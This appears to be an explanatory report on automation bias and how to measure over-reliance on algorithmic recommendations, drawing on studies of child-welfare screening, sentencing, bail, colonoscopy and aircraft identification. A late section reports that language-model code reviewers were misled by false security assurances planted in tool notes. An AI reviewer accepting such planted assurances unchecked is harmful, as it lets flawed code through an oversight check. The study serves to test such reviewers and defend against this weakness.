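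Workers were better at avoiding omission errors. Among families with 11–15 on the screen, they investigated those whose risk the tool had understated about twice as often as the others. If they had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been equal. Among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the investigation rate was roughly the same whatever score appeared on the screen. The investigations tended to support the workers' suspicions. More than half of the investigated families with an understated score of 11–15 went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

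The workers may have had an easier task than these figures suggest. A false zero changes a score only if the true number is higher, so the fault mostly hid risk in families with long records, and a worker could easily notice a long record. Some inputs also changed because officials had updated a family's file since the call. If the worker's investigation led to the update, it could have raised the family's recalculated score and made the worker look more perceptive. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these updates to matter less than the faulty queries.

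Even the correct score is only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs. The model learned partly from officials' past decisions to remove children, so the score is not a reference standard. A worker who made the same mistakes as those officials would have appeared to correct the faulty score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did not follow the scores blindly because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the right information. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with the score might not do as well. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of plant operators.

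People may also catch errors more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh and were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly lenient.

### Judges with other goals

In July 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their time there. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box to recommend an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

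The recommendation still influenced judges. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were similar in age, race, criminal record and offence. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. But the overall rate of imprisonment among eligible defendants did not change, because judges became harsher towards people without the recommendation. There was also no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges appeared to use the score less over time.

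Many of the departures from the score involved young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for five or more previous terms in jail or prison. Judges, however, have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to a defendant under 23 than to an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the chance of imprisonment for young defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with an actual rise of four points.

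A judge may agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, calls this the omitted payoff problem: a decision may serve goals other than preventing the outcome the model predicts. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the judges were right to depart from it therefore depends on how much weight youth deserves, which data on reoffending cannot settle.

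Other departures from the recommendations are harder to defend. In the highest risk category, judges were about three percentage points less likely to show leniency to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk measure to test whether judges had recognised dangers that the official score missed, and found no sign that they had. But their measure used much the same court records as the official score, so it could not capture what a judge learned in the courtroom.

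The judge also did not always make the decision to depart from the score. Most felony convictions in Virginia followed guilty pleas, and a prosecutor had often negotiated the sentence. An insurer could similarly misread its own logs by counting a manager's settlement with a customer as an analyst's decision to overrule the model.

### Whether overrides improve bail decisions

Judges have less room for other goals when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence that he may miss court or be arrested again. The judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and usually decided before the hearing.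 They overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge could look careless just for releasing more people. They used differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did in their bail study.

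About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar records, so they could not have been identified from their override rates. The difference seems to be in how judges used facts the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

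Hidden goals like those in Virginia could still explain some of the overrides. But the researchers found similar results across defendants' ages, races and severity of charges, so hidden goals are less likely to be the main explanation. The researchers compared the judges with the algorithm alone, so their results do not show whether the judges would have done better or worse without any recommendation.

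### Withholding the recommendation at random

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. Kosuke Imai, a statistician at Harvard, and his colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The tool recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

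| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In the trial, judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, but judges who did not see it agreed with it in about 70%. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 10), so a court that recorded only the 75.5% could overestimate how often its judges deferred to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the recommendations followed them, but according to the trial's counts, this is the rate for judges who did not see them.

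The trial could also measure changes in accuracy, despite selective labels. A judge makes a mistake if she releases someone who then misbehaves, or if she demands cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The second mistake cannot be observed in any single case, but random assignment should give both groups about the same number of people who would have behaved.

Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would have behaved, although the researchers do not know this number. Without the tool, the judge gives a signature bond to 60 of those 75 and wrongly demands cash from the other 15. With the tool, she gives a signature bond to 62 and wrongly demands cash from 13, which is two fewer mistakes. If the unknown number were 80, the mistakes would be 20 and 18, and the difference would still be two.

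Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the accuracy of the judge's decisions when the tool's recommendations were provided, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also did not become reliably better at knowing when to override the tool.

Used alone, the Wisconsin tool would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it. The algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city did better than most judges, but it was a different tool, and Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the tool called for cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge required it 25.2% of the time. The tool could therefore have ranked defendants well and still made more mistakes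 because its threshold was too strict.

### What acceptance and override rates can hide

In Virginia, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for leniency, while in Wisconsin they agreed with three-quarters of all recommendations. Yet the recommendations changed imprisonment near the cut-off in Virginia and agreement in Wisconsin by about the same amount, six percentage points. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would have thought the Wisconsin tool had far more influence.

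The rate also does not show whether people accept the right recommendations. In an invented example, four reviewers each see the same 100 recommendations, 90 right and ten wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Overrides rarely and well | 8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 98 |
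| Overrides often, with some skill | 18 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 92 |
| Overrides at random | 18 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 90 | 76 |

The best reviewer accepts 92% of recommendations, which might worry a manager looking for automation bias. The worst reviewer accepts most of the wrong recommendations and rejects many of the right ones, but her 18% override rate might look like healthy independence. The third reviewer overrides just as many recommendations as the worst but makes a third as many mistakes.

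People also accept recommendations for reasons other than trust in the model. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied Kentucky judges who received a recommendation in some bail cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Camner McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research, that the recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same.

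Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because she can point to the tool if a released defendant commits a crime. Several judges in Virginia described a similar worry about public criticism. A judge who accepts a recommendation for this reason may already doubt that it is right, in which case a warning about the model's accuracy would do little to change her behaviour.

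Outside pressure can also temporarily change how often people follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Following more of these recommendations hardly changed rates of misconduct.

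Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research on courts that risk tools have had at most modest effects, and that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on them. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for the few tools and mostly American courts that researchers have studied. The second is less secure. Frequent overrides do not rule out over-reliance, because judges can override many good recommendations and still accept many bad ones, as the last reviewer in the table does.

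The conclusion may also not apply to medicine or fraud review. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a right answer already exists when the person decides. In forecasting tasks, they have more often found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a model after seeing that it can be wrong. Bail decisions are forecasts, while reviewing a claim is closer to medical diagnosis because the claim is already either genuine or fraudulent.

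### Colonoscopy without the AI

A reviewer who uses recommendations well may still become worse at working without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI system marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

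The centres introduced the AI in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without it before and after its introduction, between September 2021 and March 2022. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations without AI | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

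The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. In Fortune, Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk said the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

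The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months, so other changes during the winter could have contributed to the fall in detection, such as changes in staffing, workload or reasons for referral. Suppose 40% of patients had adenomas before the change and doctors found them in 71% of those patients, a detection rate of 28.4%. The rate would fall to 22.4% if doctors found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who had them. It would also fall to 22.4% if doctors still found them in 71% of those patients but only 31.5% of the new patients had adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex removes only some of the differences between patients.

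After introducing the AI, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. This should have prevented doctors from using the AI for difficult patients and examining the easy ones without it, but it does not make patients examined after the AI's introduction comparable with those examined before.

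The small number of doctors also makes the result less certain than it looks. Treating all 1,443 examinations as independent gives the published interval, but only 19 doctors carried them out, and a few who performed poorly that winter could have affected hundreds of results. Allowing for this would probably widen the interval, which already extends almost to zero.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had only a few months to forget what they had learned over thousands of procedures. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and so searched less actively when the system was off. Lost skill would take practice to restore, but a reminder that the system is off might be enough to correct a habit. The detection rates are consistent with either explanation.

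By contrast, the colonoscopy editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and co-authors as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted detection. A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and compare unaided examinations there with those at centres that do not yet have it. This comparison would account for changes that affected every centre at the same time.

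A model's contribution is also harder to measure if people may have become less accurate without it. Suppose an insurer's analysts decided 80% of claims correctly before they had a model. After two years of using it, they decide 82% correctly with the model and 74% when it is switched off. Comparing the two current figures would suggest a gain of eight percentage points, but the analysts' accuracy has risen by only two points since the model was introduced. The insurer could detect this difference from records of unaided decisions made before the launch, as long as the claims had not become harder or easier since.

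## How to measure over-reliance

Records of accepted recommendations don't show whether the reviewer deferred to the model or had already reached the same answer. An experimenter can separate the two by having the reviewer decide twice. The reviewer reads the case and records a decision, then sees the model's recommendation and keeps or changes the decision. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) on whether people follow AI advice at the right times, 20 used some version of this design.

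Suppose a reviewer decides 1,000 yes-or-no claims in this way. The model is right on 900 of them. The reviewer's first decision is right on 70% of the claims the model gets right and 70% of the claims it gets wrong.

| | First decision right | First decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (900 cases) | 630 | 270 |
| Model wrong (100 cases) | 70 | 30 |

The reviewer and the model agree in 660 cases, 630 where both are right and 30 where both are wrong. We assume he leaves those decisions unchanged. They disagree in the other 340. In 70 of these, the reviewer is initially right, and he switches to the model's wrong answer 30% of the time, which makes 21 harmful switches. In the remaining 270, he is initially wrong, and he switches to the model's right answer 60% of the time, which makes 162 helpful switches. He ends with 700 − 21 + 162 = 841 correct decisions, so his accuracy rises from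 70% to 84.1%.

That is a large improvement, with almost eight helpful switches for every harmful one, but the model alone would have scored 90%. Of the reviewer's 159 remaining errors, 108 are wrong answers he kept although the model was right, 30 are errors he shared with the model, and only 21 are right answers he switched away from. If the insurer stopped every harmful switch, the reviewer's accuracy would reach 86.2%, still below the model's.

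### Why one figure is not enough

Other reviewers could reach the same accuracy, or a better one, in quite different ways.

| Reviewer | Right answers abandoned (of 70) | Wrong answers corrected (of 270) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes his mind | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
| Changes only when the model is right, but seldom | 0 | 141 | 84.1% |
| The reviewer in the example | 21 | 162 | 84.1% |
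| Gives in whenever the model is wrong | 70 | 211 | 84.1% |
| Always follows the model | 70 | 270 | 90.0% |
| Always picks the right one of the two answers | 0 | 270 | 97.0% |

An insurer needs to measure accuracy, harmful switching and helpful switching, and to report the model's own accuracy beside them. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the three reviewers who score 84.1%, though one of them resists every wrong recommendation and another accepts them all. Judged only on harmful switching, the best reviewer would tie with one who ignores the model. Judged only on helpful switching, a reviewer who follows the model without reading the file would get a perfect score.

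In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at correcting their own mistakes than explanations that only listed the important features. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their right answers than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only one of these results would have been misleading about the effect of the examples.

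A combined score can also mislead, because if most advice is right, people can raise the score just by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations showed no sign of helping participants tell right advice from wrong.

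In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists moved across the 25% line for tumour cells in the direction of the model's advice in 67 of 560 assisted judgements. Of these changes, 29 were helpful and 38 were harmful, so a count of switches alone suggests that the advice made judgements worse. Yet the average distance between the pathologists' estimates and the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12, evidently because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the line. Which result matters more depends on whether a hospital uses the percentage itself or only whether it is above 25%.

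### Ratios for yes-or-no decisions

An experimenter can report the reviewer's 21 harmful switches as 2.1% of all 1,000 cases, 21% of the model's 100 errors, or 30% of the 70 errors where his first decision was right. An experimenter who never recorded the first decisions would report 51%, because the reviewer ended up with the model's wrong answer in 51 of the 100 cases where the model erred, the 21 he switched and the 30 he had wrong from the start.

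Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to counting those 30 as reliance. They see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI talked into a mistake and one who could not have solved the case anyway. Their two ratios therefore leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

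relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

For the reviewer in the example, the first ratio is 162 ÷ 270 = 60% and the second is 49 ÷ 70 = 70%. The harmful switching rate is 100% minus the second ratio, or 30% here.

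The ratios leave out cases where the reviewer and the model agree, so they don't count the mistakes the two share. Suppose the model had learned from people like him, so that he shared 80 of its 100 errors instead of 30. He would then start with the right answer in only 20 of the cases the model got wrong. He could keep his answer in all 20, for a relative self-reliance of 100%, and still let the other 80 errors through.

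The ratios also count every mistake equally. A reviewer loses as much credit for following wrong advice on a close call as for following it when a signed confession in the file contradicts it. The ratios also don't show what a good score would be. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if nobody can detect which of an AI's answers are wrong, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate. A reviewer following the first policy would have a relative self-reliance of zero and would make more mistakes by trying to raise it.

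### Weight of advice for amounts

When the decision is an amount, such as a payment or a dose, a reviewer can move part of the way towards the model's figure. Rosbach and colleagues measured this shift in the pathologists' estimates with the weight of advice, which is the change in a reviewer's estimate divided by the gap between his first estimate and the model's. A reviewer who values a claim at £2,000, sees the model's estimate of £3,000 and settles on £2,300 has a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues report that this is about the average in earlier research on how people take advice.

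The measure does not include the true value of the claim, so it cannot show whether a weight of 0.3 was too high or too low. An average weight can also hide how a reviewer behaves. A reviewer with an average of 0.5 may always settle halfway between his own estimate and the model's, or he may adopt half of the model's estimates outright and ignore the rest. In the second case, the organisation would want to know which estimates he adopts.

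There are technical faults too. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, since the gap is then zero. It falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when someone overshoots it. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the true size of the effect. They used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

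normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − model| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, so this version doesn't show whether the reviewer moved towards the model or away from it. If he reacted to the model's £3,000 by cutting his own £2,000 to £1,000, the ordinary weight would be −1. The normalised weight would be 1,000 ÷ (2,000 + 1,000) = 0.33, as if he had moved towards the model.

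### Following too much or choosing badly

The reviewer in the example scores lower than the model, which suggests he should follow it more, but he also accepts wrong recommendations, which suggests he should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this kind of contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which doesn't separate how often people follow the model when they disagree with it from whether they pick the right occasions to follow it.

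Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the reviewer ends up with the model's answer. This reviewer did so in 183 of 340 disagreements, or 54%. To judge whether that is too high or too low, they compare him with an ideal decision-maker who sees the file and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the more likely one.

Suppose that 90 of the 340 disputed files contain a letter that the model cannot read. In those files, the reviewer's first answer is right 70 times and the model's is right 20 times. In the other 250, the model is always right. The ideal decision-maker would side with the reviewer whenever there is a letter and with the model otherwise, and would get 630 + 70 + 250 = 950 cases right. They would follow the model in 250 of the 340 disagreements, or 74%. The reviewer follows it in 54%, so he under-relies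 on the model in Guo and colleagues' sense, even though he accepted 21 wrong recommendations.

The reviewer falls 109 cases short of the ideal. To split this shortfall, imagine an ideal decision-maker who may follow the model only 183 times, as often as he did. She would follow it all 183 times on files without a letter and get 630 + 70 + 183 = 883 right.

reliance loss = 950 − 883 = 67 cases

discrimination loss = 883 − 841 = 42 cases

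The reviewer therefore loses more by following the model too seldom than by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that the pair could gain over the better of the two working alone, here 950 − 900 = 50 cases. This gives losses of 1.34 and 0.84, on a scale that can be compared across experiments. They also measure losses in payoffs, so an insurer could count a missed fraud as three times as bad as a wrongly rejected claim.

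This is the most informative of the measures and the hardest to obtain. It requires the reviewer's own answer to every case and estimates of how often he and the model are right on each kind of file. With too few cases or the wrong kinds of file, the ideal will be wrong. If nothing in the files shows when the model errs, the ideal decision-maker follows it every time and scores 900. The possible gain is then zero, and the scaled losses are undefined. The ideal also chooses only between the reviewer's answer and the model's, so it can't avoid the 30 errors they share. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios don't account for those errors either.

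Asking reviewers how far they rely on the model is not enough to measure over-reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Even a perfect report of how often a reviewer follows the model would not show whether they follow it at the right times.

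### How deciding first changes the result

All measures that use a first decision share a weakness. A reviewer who has just committed to an answer may treat a recommendation differently from one who sees it on opening the file, because the first has already read the evidence and may not want to contradict himself.

Designers sometimes require an initial decision for this reason, as one of several "cognitive forcing" methods that make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that have improved reliance, but *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cautions that such methods can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

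The two-step design may therefore understate both kinds of switching. Suppose that when the model's answer comes first, the reviewer in the example abandons 40% of the answers he would have got right and corrects 80% of those he would have got wrong. He then makes 28 harmful switches and 216 helpful ones, and his accuracy is 88.8%. The experiment would have underestimated both his harmful switching, at 30%, and his accuracy, at 84.1%. An insurer that made its staff decide first to curb automation bias would reduce it but would also have more wrong decisions. With a less accurate model, the same change could reduce wrong decisions.

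To measure the effect of showing reviewers the recommendation before or after they make their own decision, the organisation can assign cases to the two orders at random. It can then compare the final decisions, separately for right and wrong recommendations. Reviewers who see the recommendation first make no initial decision, so the organisation can compare only the totals of final decisions. For a third set of cases, reviewers should decide twice without seeing a recommendation, to show how often they change their minds unprompted.

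### The same advice from a person or a machine

A reviewer who abandons a correct answer when a machine contradicts him might have done the same if a person had contradicted him. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised this objection to the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. An experimenter can test for this by giving people the same advice and changing only the name of its source.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, responded to advice when identifying aircraft. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw an identification from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could revise their own. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing.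 The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
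| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The first row is slightly higher than the second in both groups, but neither difference is statistically significant, so the table does not show that the word "AI" had an effect of its own. The cadets did respond to the claim about testing, changing their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was said to have a good record. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but it could not have made them more accurate, because in this experiment the "tested" adviser's advice was no more likely to be right.

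The table combines right and wrong advice, so it measures deference in general. A test for automation bias needs to count harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, separately for advice labelled as a model's and advice labelled as a colleague's. Suppose the claims reviewer gave up 21 of his 70 right answers when he believed a model had contradicted him, and 18 when he believed a colleague had. Three of the 21 would then be due to his belief that the advice came from a model, and the rest to a readiness to yield to any adviser. All 21 would still count as automation bias, but training him about the failings of computers could be expected to prevent three at most.

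Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants followed wrong advice, but only for the AI adviser. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would settle the question, the rates were 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public. The denominator is again a problem. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 easy trials with AI advice, and the 3.9% is a share of 516. The denominator therefore appears to include nearly all the trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. An analysis limited to wrong AI advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, gives estimates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

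By the same count, "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, was about 45% in both groups, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But if the 516 trials include those where the AI agreed with the cadet, a cadet who was right and kept his answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The conclusion is unreliable unless those trials are excluded.

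The cadets still followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The two surveys were also three years apart. The rates themselves are uncertain, because the paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% and 23%, about twice those in its text. The experiment included rounds without advice, but participants could not revise their answers in those rounds, so they do not show how often people change their minds unprompted.

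### Planting errors in a live queue

People may behave differently in an experiment than at work, where they have a backlog of cases to close. To measure over-reliance in daily work, an organisation can take cases whose right answer it already knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the queue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a proposal of this sort, called "reliance drills".

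The share of planted errors that reviewers accept can overstate the harm from false recommendations, because reviewers might have got some of those cases wrong anyway. The organisation should therefore send the same cases, without any recommendation, to other reviewers chosen at random. If the first group accepts 51 out of 100 planted errors and the second group gets 30 of the same cases wrong, the false recommendations account for about 21 of the mistakes.

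Planting errors takes time from real work. At five minutes a case, 100 planted cases take more than eight hours, and twice that with the comparison group. Planting can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a model is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, planting another 20 errors among them triples the number of wrong recommendations. Reviewers who notice may check more carefully than usual, or lose confidence in the recommendations that are right. A lower rate of planting avoids this but gives less precise results. A reviewer who accepts 6 of 20 planted errors might have a true acceptance rate between about 12% and 54%, which is far too wide a range to judge one person by. It makes sense to pool the results for a whole team and keep them out of individual appraisals.

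The most serious risk of testing reviewers with planted errors is that someone acts on one. An organisation should use copies of closed cases, never an open claim or a patient waiting for a diagnosis, and its software should block any resulting payment, rejection or prescription. Staff should know in advance that some cases will be tests, but not which ones. They should learn the right answer soon after each test, or they may learn something untrue from the false recommendation. The organisation must also exclude the planted cases from its performance figures and from the data for the next model.

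As in the experiments with clinicians, made-up errors may be easier to catch than the model's real ones, so a random audit is a better source of test errors.

### Withholding recommendations at random

The alternative is to withhold the recommendation in a random share of real cases, as the Dane County trial did with judges. The system still calculates and stores its recommendation for those cases. This method doesn't require anyone to decide a case twice or show anyone a deliberately false recommendation.

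If the reviewer in the 1,000-case example behaves as he did there, the comparison will look like this:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model | 66.0% | 84.3% |
| Right, when the model is right | 70% | 88% |
| Right, when the model is wrong | 70% | 49% |
| Right overall | 70% | 84.1% |

The first row can be calculated without knowing the right answers. As in Dane County, most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation, and seeing it raises agreement by only about 18 points. The other rows require a reference standard for at least a random sample of the cases. They measure the benefit of right recommendations (18 points) and the harm of wrong ones (21 points) across the whole set of cases, but they cannot show in which cases the reviewer changed his mind.

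Withholding a useful model's recommendations leads to more errors. If the insurer hides the recommendation in 5% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer will get about seven more of those 50 wrong. The insurer can prevent some of these errors by revealing the recommendation after he records his decision and letting him revise that decision before it takes effect. This also provides both a first and a final decision for each withheld case. But a reviewer who knows he will see the recommendation later may put less effort into his first answer.

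If a missed warning could kill someone, as with some drug interactions, the organisation may have to show the recommendation every time, and the results won't cover such cases. For all other cases, software should choose at random which recommendations to hide. If reviewers can ask to see a hidden recommendation, they will do so for the hardest cases, and the cases reviewed with and without recommendations will no longer be alike.

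The method is also slow when the model is accurate. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and 5% of all recommendations are hidden from reviewers, an insurer needs 20,000 cases to collect 100 model errors that reviewers judged without help. Even then, its estimate of the harm would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Planting errors lets the insurer estimate the same harm within days, but those errors are artificial, so a large organisation has reason to use both methods.

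The comparison will also make the model look better than it is if using the model has made reviewers less careful when they work without it, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists.

### Language models as reviewers

Some organisations now use a language model to review another program's output and decide whether to accept it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether such reviewers defer as people do. They asked eleven configurations of language models to judge whether pieces of C or C++ code contained a security flaw, and supplied notes from a code-analysis program. The code came in pairs, one version with a flaw and one that programmers had repaired, usually by adding a check.

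Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same code. This separates the effect of a note being false from the effect of having a note at all, much as the West Point experiment kept the advice the same and changed the label.

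False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. When given an alarm, a model tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, but it often accepted an assurance without looking. The security analysts in Bono's phishing experiment also deferred more clearly when the agent wrongly cleared an email than when it wrongly flagged one.

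Accuracy alone would have hidden part of the effect of false notes. A model that already flags nearly every piece of code cannot flag many more, so a false alarm seems to have no effect. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved the verdicts toward its claim. In a repeat of the experiment on seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts further than false alarms by an average of 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), on a scale where 1 is a complete change of verdict. They acknowledge that the size of this gap still depends on how readily a model flags code in the first place.

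Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but failed on new code. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. Under false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. The models judged each function in isolation, with notes the researchers had deliberately made false, so the rates may differ in a company's own code.

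## How the two errors combine when reviewed decisions become training data

Suppose a model recommends the wrong decision in 10% of cases, and people review every recommendation. If the reviewers, judging alone, would make the same mistake in one in five of those cases, they correct the rest, and 2% of all final decisions are wrong. If the model learned the reviewers' mistakes, they might agree with it in four in five of the cases it gets wrong, and 8% of all final decisions would be wrong.

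Automation bias then takes away some of the corrections. If reviewers give up 30% of the corrections they would have made, the share of cases that end wrong rises from 2% to 4.4% where most mistakes are separate, and from 8% to 8.6% where most are shared. In general:

share of cases that end wrong = m × [1 − (1 − s) × (1 − a)]

Here m is the model's error rate, s is the share of its errors that the reviewers would also make, and a is the share of corrections they give up. The formula does not count correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject.

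| Model's errors that reviewers would also make | Cases wrong without automation bias | Cases wrong with automation bias | Recommendations overridden, with automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 2% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Four in five | 8% | 8.6% | 1.4% |

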